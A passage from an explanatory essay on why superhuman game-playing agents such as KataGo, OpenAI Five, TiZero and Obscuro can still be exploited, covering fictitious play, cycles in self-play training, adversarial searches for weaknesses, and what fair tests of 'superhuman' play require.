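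Fictitious play gets out of this cycle. If a version repeats its predecessor's throw whenever two throws are equally good, the first ten versions are one rock, three papers and six scissors. Against a random choice among those ten, always throwing rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 30%, a gain of 0.3 per round. As the history grows, the three throws become more balanced:

| Versions so far | Exploitability of the latest version | Exploitability of the average |
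|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

The latest version still makes the same throw every round, so anyone who knows it can win every time. Only the average becomes safe.

This guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game. Each version must train against the whole history of earlier versions and be a best response to that history. An approximate best response is enough if the approximation keeps improving, according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). In a real match, the agent must play the average strategy rather than the newest one.

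### How practical training departs from the theory

Large projects rarely train an agent against all its past versions or deploy an average of them. OpenAI Five trained mostly against its latest version, and the public played against a recent network.

Heinrich and Silver tested how much this matters in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough that exploitability can be measured exactly. Their agent had two neural networks. One learned a best response to the other player's past behaviour, and the other approximated the agent's average strategy by imitating its own past best responses. The agent reached an exploitability of 0.06, whereas a standard learning method without the averaging network failed to converge. Training also failed when Heinrich and Silver trained the averaging network only on recent behaviour instead of a sample of the whole history.

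A substitute that needs less computation is to average the numbers inside the network over the course of training. Straka and colleagues did this for their Generals.io agent, averaging over roughly the last thousand training steps. From step 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, equivalent to winning about 59% of games between them. The researchers suggest that the averaged network retains behaviour against opponents the latest network no longer meets. That is plausible, but a direct match between two networks does not measure how exploitable either one is.

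Averaging may also matter less than the theory implies. Straka and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rudolph and others, which found that a carefully tuned simple method was at least as hard to exploit in standard test games as methods built on fictitious play. The lack of averaging is therefore probably not the main reason people could beat the large agents.

The weaknesses more likely remain because self-play doesn't meet the requirement of a best response. An exact best response accounts for everything an opponent could do. If surrounding a ring beats the current KataGo, a best response to KataGo will surround rings, and later versions will have to learn to stop it. But training only reinforces plans that the network has tried, and a network learning to play well will hardly ever surround a ring by accident.

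Self-play makes this problem worse because both sides use the same network. When KataGo wrongly rates a ring of its stones as safe, the copy playing against it makes the same error and doesn't attack the ring. Neither side loses games because of the mistake, so training doesn't correct it.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play usually finds the exploits that are easy to discover, and the agent learns to resist them. The weaknesses left in a heavily trained agent tend to look strange to people because ordinary attempts to win did not uncover them.

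Self-play also can't prepare an agent for actions that the developers left out of training. The one-on-one Dota 2 agent never faced an early magic wand in self-play because no copy of it could buy one, and several poker programs solved a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. Even perfect fictitious play would have found only the equilibrium of the simplified game, and that strategy can be easy to exploit in the full game.

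### Do cycles disappear at high skill?

Training against the latest version would be safe if beating it meant beating all earlier versions too. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) examined this assumption in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f that completely determines the results:

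φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, raising an agent's rating, f, improves its results against everyone. If the game is purely cyclic, each agent's results average out to zero over all opponents, so an agent that gains against some opponents must lose ground against others.

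They then compared four training methods in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The final agent from self-play did worst. But all the versions that self-play had produced, treated as one population, slightly beat two of the other three methods. This fits the rock-paper-scissors example, where the full set of versions was much harder to exploit than the newest one.

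Czarnecki and colleagues argued a year later that games people enjoy are different from Blotto. They sampled about 1,000 agents for each game they studied, varying how far the agents looked ahead, and sorted them into groups of comparable strength. In the real games, including tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of Go, the groups were largest at medium strength and shrank as strength increased, whereas in Blotto they kept growing. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning-top shape in records of chess games from two online servers.

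The two papers disagree less than Wang and colleagues suggest when they present the KataGo result as evidence against the later one. Balduzzi and Czarnecki worked on both. The earlier paper is mainly about how to train agents when a game has cycles, and the later one is about where in a game the cycles occur. It is still an open question whether cycles are reliably small once an agent is stronger than any human.

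KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and an amateur beats the adversary, so these players can't be ranked in an order where each one beats everyone below it. This is also a problem for the sorting method that Czarnecki and colleagues used, which computes the equilibrium mixture of all the agents in a sample and puts every agent in that mixture into the top group. In a sample of only KataGo, the adversary and the amateur, the mixture would include all three, so the amateur would share the top group with KataGo.

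The earlier evidence could not have shown this, because none of the sampled agents or chess players had trained to beat one particular opponent. The agents either tried to play well or deliberately tried to lose, and the chess players were presumably trying to win against whoever they met. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

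The spinning top may still be an accurate picture of Go. Czarnecki and colleagues predict that cycles shrink as play approaches the equilibrium, and KataGo may be much further from it than its rating suggests. If so, the theory offers little reassurance about any particular superhuman agent, because a rating doesn't show how close the agent is to the equilibrium. Czarnecki and colleagues also mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five and argue that cycles may trouble learning algorithms more than humans.

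The other cases fit this explanation but test it less well. OpenAI Five beat OG and lost ten times to one team in the Arena. That team never played OG, but OG would probably have won, which would complete a cycle.

### The cases compared

Poker results in the table are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g).

| Agent | Access | Attempts | Found by | Skill needed | Success | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
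| Dota 2, one-on-one | Public event | Over 1,000 games | People | Low for creep pulling | At least 50 wins | Not reported |
| Smash Bros. | Two tournaments | Not reported | One player | Very low | Not reported | Probably, but no human retest |
| Quake III | Unlimited practice | 6 hours on one map, 12 on changing maps | Professional testers | High | Consistent wins on one map, 25% on changing maps | Not reported |
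| OpenAI Five | Open arena for 78 hours | 7,257 games | People | Very high | Ten wins by one team | Unknown, never retested |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | One live game after five losses to other versions | 1 game | A professional | High | 1 win | Similar tricks beat two later agents |
| Claudico | Long match | 80,000 hands | Professionals | Very high | 92 mbb/g | Not reported |
| Libratus | Long match with nightly records | 120,000 hands | Nobody, as far as the results show | – | Lost by 147 mbb/g | Nightly additions |
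| Four older poker programs | Full access to their strategies | Automated search | A computer | Beyond human ability | Over 3,000 mbb/g | Not reported |
| KataGo | Free download | About six years of computing on one graphics processor | A computer, then copied by people | Strong amateur | Computer 97%, Pelrine 14 of 15 | Against the old attack, but not new ones |

The success column mixes different kinds of measurements. Only the Quake III and KataGo rows give a win rate for known people carrying out a known plan. The other rows give a count of wins, a streak or a single game.

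The exploits that took the least skill worked against agents with narrow training, such as the Smash Bros. agent. OpenAI Five had trained on many more situations, and beating it repeatedly took much more skill. Human players had failed to beat KataGo for years before a computer found a plan that worked. This pattern suggests that longer training removes the easy exploits, although the games differ too much to prove it.

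Scripts like the one that controlled OpenAI Five's purchases are an exception to this pattern. More training can't change a script, but a developer can replace it once it causes losses. In positions with rings, by contrast, KataGo could play every move it needed to save its stones, but each round of retraining covered only some of the possible rings.

An exploit can be harder to find than to use, or the reverse. The cyclic attack took a great deal of computing power to discover, yet a club player reported using it successfully. The attack on the older poker programs was much simpler to design, but nobody could carry it out at a table.

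### Recent searches for weaknesses

Newer studies look for such weaknesses systematically. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) studied TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Samvelyan's method, MADRID, searches for starting positions in which a weaker agent does better than TiZero. Samvelyan compared TiZero with 48 versions saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game.

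MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by which area the ball is in. For each area and each weaker agent that it compares with TiZero, it stores the worst position for TiZero found so far. It repeatedly takes one of these positions and moves the players and the ball slightly. The weaker agent then plays against TiZero from the new position, and TiZero plays against itself. If the weaker agent outperforms TiZero by more than it did from the stored position, the new position replaces the stored one.

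In around 90% of the positions that MADRID found, the weaker agent did better than TiZero. The weaker agent scored about 70% of the time, even though each trial lasted only 128 steps of a game that normally has 3,000. From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the weaker agents on average, so an average over ordinary positions can be a poor guide to the worst ones. The percentages may be a little high, because each position got only four trials and MADRID keeps the most extreme results, including some that were partly luck.

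TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal, but an opponent may have no way to cause the positions in which it makes these mistakes. Another weakness looks easier to exploit. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of taking the ball. In one example, an opponent who ran slowly got past three defenders and scored. Any opponent can choose to run slowly, but TiZero presumably never faced this in self-play because its copies always sprinted.

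Training against copies of itself can even make an agent worse against others. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested TactiCrafter, a language-model agent that plays team games in Minecraft. In one game, 20 rounds of self-play took it from beating the built-in opponents by an average of 3 points to losing by 5.2. In another game, where the opponent's strategy mattered less, it improved from losing by 8 points to losing by 1.8 after 15 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment only three times, but the difference between the games is what we would expect if self-play had specialised the agent against itself.

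Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a more drastic attack. The attacker removes some of an agent's legal actions before it chooses, and learns which removals do the most damage. In the largest game, a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards and 5,531 situations for the agent under attack, the average results per hand were:

| Condition | Agent's result per hand |
|---|---|
| All actions available | −0.09 |
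| Random removal | −0.63 |
| Learned removal | −3.00 |

In the standard six-card game, Kujur compared the learned attack with random removal in the same number of situations, about 65. The agent lost 2.32 per hand to the learned attack and 1.03 to the random one, so the learned attack did not succeed just by removing more. The effect isn't limited to poker, since learned removal also did more harm than random removal in a chase game on a grid.

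The attacker changes the rules here, so this is not an exploit in the usual sense. Even a perfect player would lose value without its best actions, so training cannot prevent all of the damage. Kujur also reports that self-play made the damage worse, with a loss of 0.975 compared with 0.841 against a fixed opponent. The second figure has a margin of error of 0.36, so this is weak evidence.

The study tells us more about where an agent is fragile. A few decisions matter far more than the rest, and random tests mostly miss them. OpenAI Five's item script had a similar effect because it took away the agent's choice of what to buy.

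Straka and colleagues provide the best recent counterexample. Their agent trained only against its current self, yet even the strongest human players usually lost to it. Generals.io creates a new map for every game, which may have helped as the changing maps did in Quake III. But the researchers did not train an attacker against the agent. They judged it by its results on the ladder and against other bots, and KataGo would have passed a similar test despite its weaknesses.

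### What the remedies achieved

Varying the training conditions seems to help against unfamiliar opponents. Samvelyan's MAESTRO method chooses maps and opponents together, favouring combinations in which the agent falls furthest short of what seems possible. In a tag game and a racing game, MAESTRO's agents did better on unseen maps than agents from six other training methods. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test map. However, none of these opponents had trained specifically to beat MAESTRO's agents, so the results are better evidence of average-case strength than of resistance to exploits.

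Random variation in training is a less convincing defence against a deliberate attack. Kujur trained agents with randomly missing actions to prepare them for the learned attack. One version reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 per hand, though the margins of error overlapped, and another did not help. OpenAI reported better results from randomising its Dota 2 training, but without a controlled comparison.

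Exploiter agents search directly for weaknesses, which brings training closer to using best responses. Czarnecki and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train against many opponents. They grouped agents by strength and proved that if a training pool contains every member of one group, any new agent that beats the whole pool must belong to a stronger group. In their simulations, training with small pools went in cycles, while training with large enough pools nearly always led to the strongest agents.

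In a large game, though, nobody can check whether a pool of strategies is complete. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently. AlphaStar's league produced a very strong agent that still marched its army back and forth. In Go, a new attacker could still beat a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence.

Wu added seeded positions to KataGo's training, which made the cyclic attack much less successful but did not stop new variants of it. The method also depends on someone finding the weakness first.

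When Libratus repaired its strategy overnight, it had the advantage of computing strong play against any opponent rather than a counter to one attack, but nobody tested how much these repairs contributed to its win.

Computing an equilibrium is the only remedy with a proven limit on how much any opponent can gain. Cepheus could closely meet the theory's conditions because limit hold'em is small enough for computers to go through every decision. In Go, Dota 2 or no-limit poker, developers can make exploits rarer and harder to find but have no comparable way to show that none are left.

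## What superhuman can mean when people win repeatedly

Researchers use "superhuman" for several different achievements, and few of them require the program to be unbeatable. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and KataGo each meet some of these standards and fail others, so people who agree on all of a program's results can still disagree about whether it is superhuman.

### Five standards

The easiest standard for a superhuman AI to meet is beating nearly all players. AlphaStar's final version had a higher rating than 99.8% of players on its ladder, but Grandmasters won 45% of their games against it.

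Headlines about superhuman AI usually rely on a match against a champion. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one, and people concluded that human dominance was over despite his win. Lee later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", as Gleave and colleagues recall, but five games can't establish that. A champion is also not always the strongest opponent. Irpan noted that one ranking site had OG, the reigning world champions, in 11th place when OpenAI Five beat them.

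Elo ratings let researchers compare an AI with human players without holding a match between them. Wang and colleagues counted KataGo as superhuman once its estimated rating passed the top human's, which happened at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated it was at least 500 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 95% of games.

A harder standard is to keep beating the best humans after they have had time to study the program. A still harder one is to have a proven limit on how much any opponent could gain. The last standard is perfect play, which *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines as choosing an optimal move in every legal position.

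| Standard | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (final version) | Cepheus | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats nearly all players | Yes, with 17 heroes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beats the champion in one match | Yes | No | Probably too close to tell | Yes, judging by ratings |
| Beats the best humans after they study it | Probably not | No | Could lose only by a tiny margin | Not in 2022, unknown in 2026 |
| Has a proven limit on exploitability | No | No | Yes | No |
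| Plays perfectly | No | No | Almost | No |

Cepheus has a proven limit on how much any opponent can win from it on average, but it doesn't clearly meet the easier standard of beating human champions. It won so little from the best older poker programs that a champion who played as well as they did could easily finish ahead of it after 100,000 hands.

In Scientific American's 2024 article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the studies of attacks on KataGo, said that his team had started using "typically superhuman". Both phrases fit the evidence. Wu estimated that large rings of stones that aren't already safe occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo would lose at most about one ordinary game in a thousand by misjudging them. But an opponent who builds a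 ring on purpose can use the same mistake to win most games.

### The dispute over superhuman Go programs

In early 2023 a writer on the discussion site LessWrong argued that if strong human players can beat the strongest Go program, there are probably no superhuman Go programs. The writer had first assumed that the adversary trained against KataGo was a strong Go player whose wins no human could copy, but novices could beat it and Pelrine could copy its strategy.

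*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*. Several readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go. The author had used "solved" loosely, for games in which humans can't beat the programs, and wanted to say that Go now belonged with StarCraft rather than chess. The readers were right, and the author changed the title. Their objection does not affect the argument, because a program can be superhuman without having solved its game.

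A more substantial objection was that a machine had found the exploit. One commenter called the framing misleading because the search had used roughly 7–14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation, and compared it to studying the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer before playing him. If the computer found a way to beat one of his favourite openings, the person who played it would still deserve credit for the win.

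The commenter replied that this comparison leaves out the kind of access involved. If someone queried a simulator of Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, it would be "borderline" whether that person had really beaten him. Another reader expected Carlsen to have an answer ready if anyone found a flaw in his opening.

The computation needed for the search is a good reason not to say that humans are better at Go than KataGo, or that they would have found the exploit by themselves. But it is a poor defence of the claim that KataGo beats the best humans after they have studied it. People had to run the search only once, and Pelrine then played without a computer's help. Anyone can download KataGo and query it as often as they like, so its opponents have the access that Carlsen's opponents lack.

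The post is therefore right about the KataGo of 2022 if "superhuman" means that prepared humans can't beat it, but wrong if the word means beating nearly all players or having a higher rating than the top professional. The title also covers every Go program, and some readers doubted that the evidence supported such a broad claim.

### What a 3.5% win rate proves

The commenter who had objected to the cost also suspected that only KataGo had the problem, because the adversary won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Tony Wang replied for the research team that even 3.5% was far too much for such a weak player. The top human had an Elo rating of 3,828 at the time. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of about

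3,828 − 400 × log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 3,250,

which would be among the best 250 players in the world. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% against them by ordinary play should take at least a top professional. Yet the adversary had lost to Wang, a novice. It also won these games by capturing rings, the same way it beat KataGo.

Repeated human wins are convincing evidence that both programs have a flaw. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a much weaker player almost never wins by luck. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent would win about one game in 100,000 under the Elo formula.

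The argument doesn't show how exploitable the programs are, though. An attacker that loses 96.5% of its games does far worse than a perfect player would, so its result gives no useful lower bound on their exploitability. Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero are better evidence, because he won more often than he lost. The attacker's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo shows that a weakness exists, but not that a person could use it to win repeatedly.

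Other tests suggested that the problem was widespread. Wu set up positions with rings by hand and found that another program, MiniGo, misjudged them as badly as the others did. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed similar mistakes by two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and Fine Art. Tony Wang acknowledged that misjudging a constructed position is weaker evidence than losing a whole game, but the commenter withdrew the objection.

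### Losing sometimes without being exploitable

A 3.5% win rate would mean much less in a game with hidden information, where even a perfect player loses some games to weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player picks each throw at random with equal probability and still loses a third of all rounds on average.

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, described in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), plays Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Players are not told when they are in check, and they win by capturing the enemy king.

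Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. Before each move, it samples up to a few hundred of these positions and builds a tree of possible continuations that accounts for what the opponent might believe. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for that tree, using the ordinary chess program Stockfish to evaluate the positions where the tree ends. If the result is a mixture of moves, Obscuro picks one at random.

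In August 2024 the top-ranked player on Chess.com's Fog of War list lost to Obscuro by 16 games to 4. They played ten games a day for two days, so the player could analyse the first ten overnight. Two equally strong players would produce a result this lopsided in about 1.2% of such matches. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against players with lower ratings. Zhang and Sandholm call Obscuro superhuman on this evidence.

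Yet with some luck, anyone can beat Obscuro in three moves. White moves a pawn to c4, and Black occasionally answers by moving a pawn to d5. White then moves the queen to a4, where it attacks the black king along a diagonal, but Black can't see the queen. If Black pushes the pawn again instead of blocking the diagonal, White captures the king.

Black can't guard against this every time, because after the first two pawn moves no reply protects both the king and the pawn on d5. If Black always protected the king, White could ignore the diagonal and win the pawn. So Black has to take some risk, and White sometimes guesses right. Zhang and Sandholm think such quick losses are probably part of optimal play, which is plausible but unproven, since nobody has solved the game.

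The losses are rare. In 10,000 games of Obscuro's self-play, ten ended within six moves on each side, all because one player had left the king open to a queen on that diagonal or the matching one. Obscuro also won 1,000 games in a row against an opponent that moved at random, so its true loss rate against that opponent is probably below 0.3%.

To show that the queen move is an exploit, someone would have to play it repeatedly and score better overall than White could against a perfect opponent. A few quick wins are not enough, because the same plan may do badly in other games. Winning slightly more than half the games as White is not enough either, because White scored 57.5% when Obscuro played itself, so moving first seems to be a real advantage.

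A strong program can also lose by taking risks against players it could have beaten safely. In one endgame against itself, Obscuro was slightly behind and could give up a rook to attack the hidden king. By choosing randomly between two bishop moves, it would win immediately half the time and otherwise fall far behind. This is probably the best option against a perfect opponent. Against a beginner, it would be better to play on and wait for a mistake, but Obscuro does not adjust to its opponent. Its three losses to lower-rated players are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a flaw.

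Obscuro may still be exploitable for other reasons. To keep its calculations manageable, it ignores some positions that could matter, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory. It also chooses among at most three moves and often plays only the one it rates highest. This restriction made it stronger, scoring 70.2% against a version without it, but also makes it more predictable. An opponent who could predict every move would know where all of Obscuro's pieces were, as in ordinary chess, while Obscuro still couldn't see all of theirs. One night of study was probably not enough to learn these habits.

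### The gap between strong and perfect play

In most games nobody can measure how far a strong program is from perfect play. Kong and colleagues chose two games small enough for a computer to check every move. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a 6 × 7 grid and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

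The researchers trained agents with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which combines self-play with search much as KataGo does. They also trained a version with help from a solver, a program that knows the perfect moves. This version still learned by self-play, but its training also rewarded agreement with the solver's choices. For each version, they checked 60 games that the agents played against themselves and a few dozen positions reached by random moves:

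| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in full games | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's help | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's help | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
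| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's help | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The Connect Four agent trained only by self-play usually made its first mistake on the first or second move. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless, because the solver also gives faster wins a higher score. Others turned a winning position into a draw or a loss.

In Chomp, every mistake from a winning position gives the opponent a forced win. The self-play agents chose a losing first move in all 60 games on both boards, so an opponent with the solver could have won every time. On square boards, the same method matched the solver on every winning turn in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves, but rectangular boards have no such simple solution.

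As with KataGo's rings, the opponent sometimes failed to punish these mistakes. In Connect Four, players won from 117 of 814 positions that the solver had scored as lost for them. The network learns from the final result, so these games trained it to rate losing positions as good.

The solver-trained agent made no mistakes in 60 games of 10 × 11 Chomp from the usual starting position but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. An agent doesn't need to handle positions that no opponent can force on it, so it can be unexploitable without playing perfectly in Kong and colleagues' sense. But games against itself can't establish that it is unexploitable, because another opponent might lead it into positions it has never practised.

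Kong and colleagues use "superhuman" for play that is above human level or better than that of strong existing programs. They judged their agents with a solver rather than against people, so the results are good evidence that self-play can stop well short of perfect play, but not that these agents are superhuman.

### The Arimaa Challenge

To count as superhuman even against prepared opponents, a program must face people who have had a real chance to prepare. The Arimaa Challenge was an attempt to arrange this, long before the matches with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the board game Arimaa in 2002, after the computer Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be difficult for computers. A turn consists of up to four steps, so a player has about 17,000 possible moves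 on average.

Syed offered $10,000 to whoever could write a program that beat selected human players on an ordinary computer before 2020. The rules for the first match, in Arimaa's *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb* (2004), gave people several ways to learn about the program:

- Before the final selection, each program had to play at least 20 rated games online at full strength, including six against at least three different humans.
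- Developers could not change a program by hand once they had submitted it, although it could learn automatically between games.
- The match lasted eight games, with at most one a day, and the human could study earlier games in between.
- After the match, anyone could play against the program online.

These rules limited the human's practice against the final program, because the qualifying games took place before the developers submitted it and open access began only after the match. But players could spend the following year practising against the old program, which was useful if the next challenger played similarly.

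Humans won the Arimaa Challenge every year from 2004 to 2014, taking 82 of 97 games according to the yearly results on the Arimaa website. By 2015, a program had to beat three people, playing at least three games against each, to win the prize. That year Sharp, written by David Wu, who later developed KataGo, won the prize with a score of 7–2. It had already won 28 of 30 screening games against humans, which gave people some chance to see how it played.

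The result was less decisive than the score suggests. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu wrote that "likely some luck was necessary" and described Sharp as at least close to the level of top players. A program as strong as its opponents would win seven or more of nine games about 9% of the time. Sharp had also gained around 400 Elo points since the 2014 competition, enough to beat its older versions in about ten games out of eleven, so practice against earlier programs was a poor guide to the new one. The challenge ended with this win, so the defenders had no rematch the following year.

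### What a fair test needs

Several recent tests gave one strong opponent more games than OG had against OpenAI Five:

| Agent | Game | Opponent | Chance to study the agent | Agent's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | World champions | Almost none | 2–0 |
| Sharp | Arimaa | Three selected players | Screening games | 7–2 |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | One night between two days of play | 16–4 |
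| Ataraxos | Stratego | Most decorated player | Three weeks | 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | Two strongest players | Up to two months, with public replays | 189–67 and 32–18 |

The tests of Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, from 2025 and 2026, come closest to the standard of beating the best humans after those humans have studied the program. Neither test included many experts working together, as the professionals who played the poker program Libratus did, so it is still unknown what a group could find.

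Keeping the agent frozen may seem unfair, because a human champion could learn from a loss. A human who could not learn, and whom opponents could test millions of times, would probably have exploitable habits too. Both sides should be free to adapt in a test of who is better at learning a game, but a program should stay frozen while people test whether it is safe from exploits, because that is how they will normally encounter it.

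If a frozen agent always plays the same move in the same position, someone who beats it once by luck can memorise the game and replay it. Tony Wang mentioned this as a known way to beat Go programs and distinguished it from the cyclic attack, which works without repeating a particular sequence. A replayed win exploits the agent, but adding some randomness to the agent's moves may be enough to stop it. A test should therefore check whether a plan still works when the game takes a different course.

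The version tested also has to match the claim. OpenAI Five's results apply to Dota 2 with 17 heroes, and the limit on Cepheus's expected losses applies only to two-player limit hold'em. For programs that search, strength also depends on computing time. KataGo used 100,000 visits per move in one of Pelrine's wins, whereas the adversary had also beaten it at ten million, so a reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened version. KataGo was weaker at 100,000 visits than at ten million, but 100,000 is still hundreds of times more than it needed to pass the top human's rating.

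Even a generous test can miss an exploit that people are unlikely to find by themselves. Before 2022 KataGo would probably have passed any test in which professionals studied it without a computer's help, but the same version would have failed once they had seen the adversary's games. Whether a program can beat prepared humans therefore depends partly on what tools they may use to prepare.
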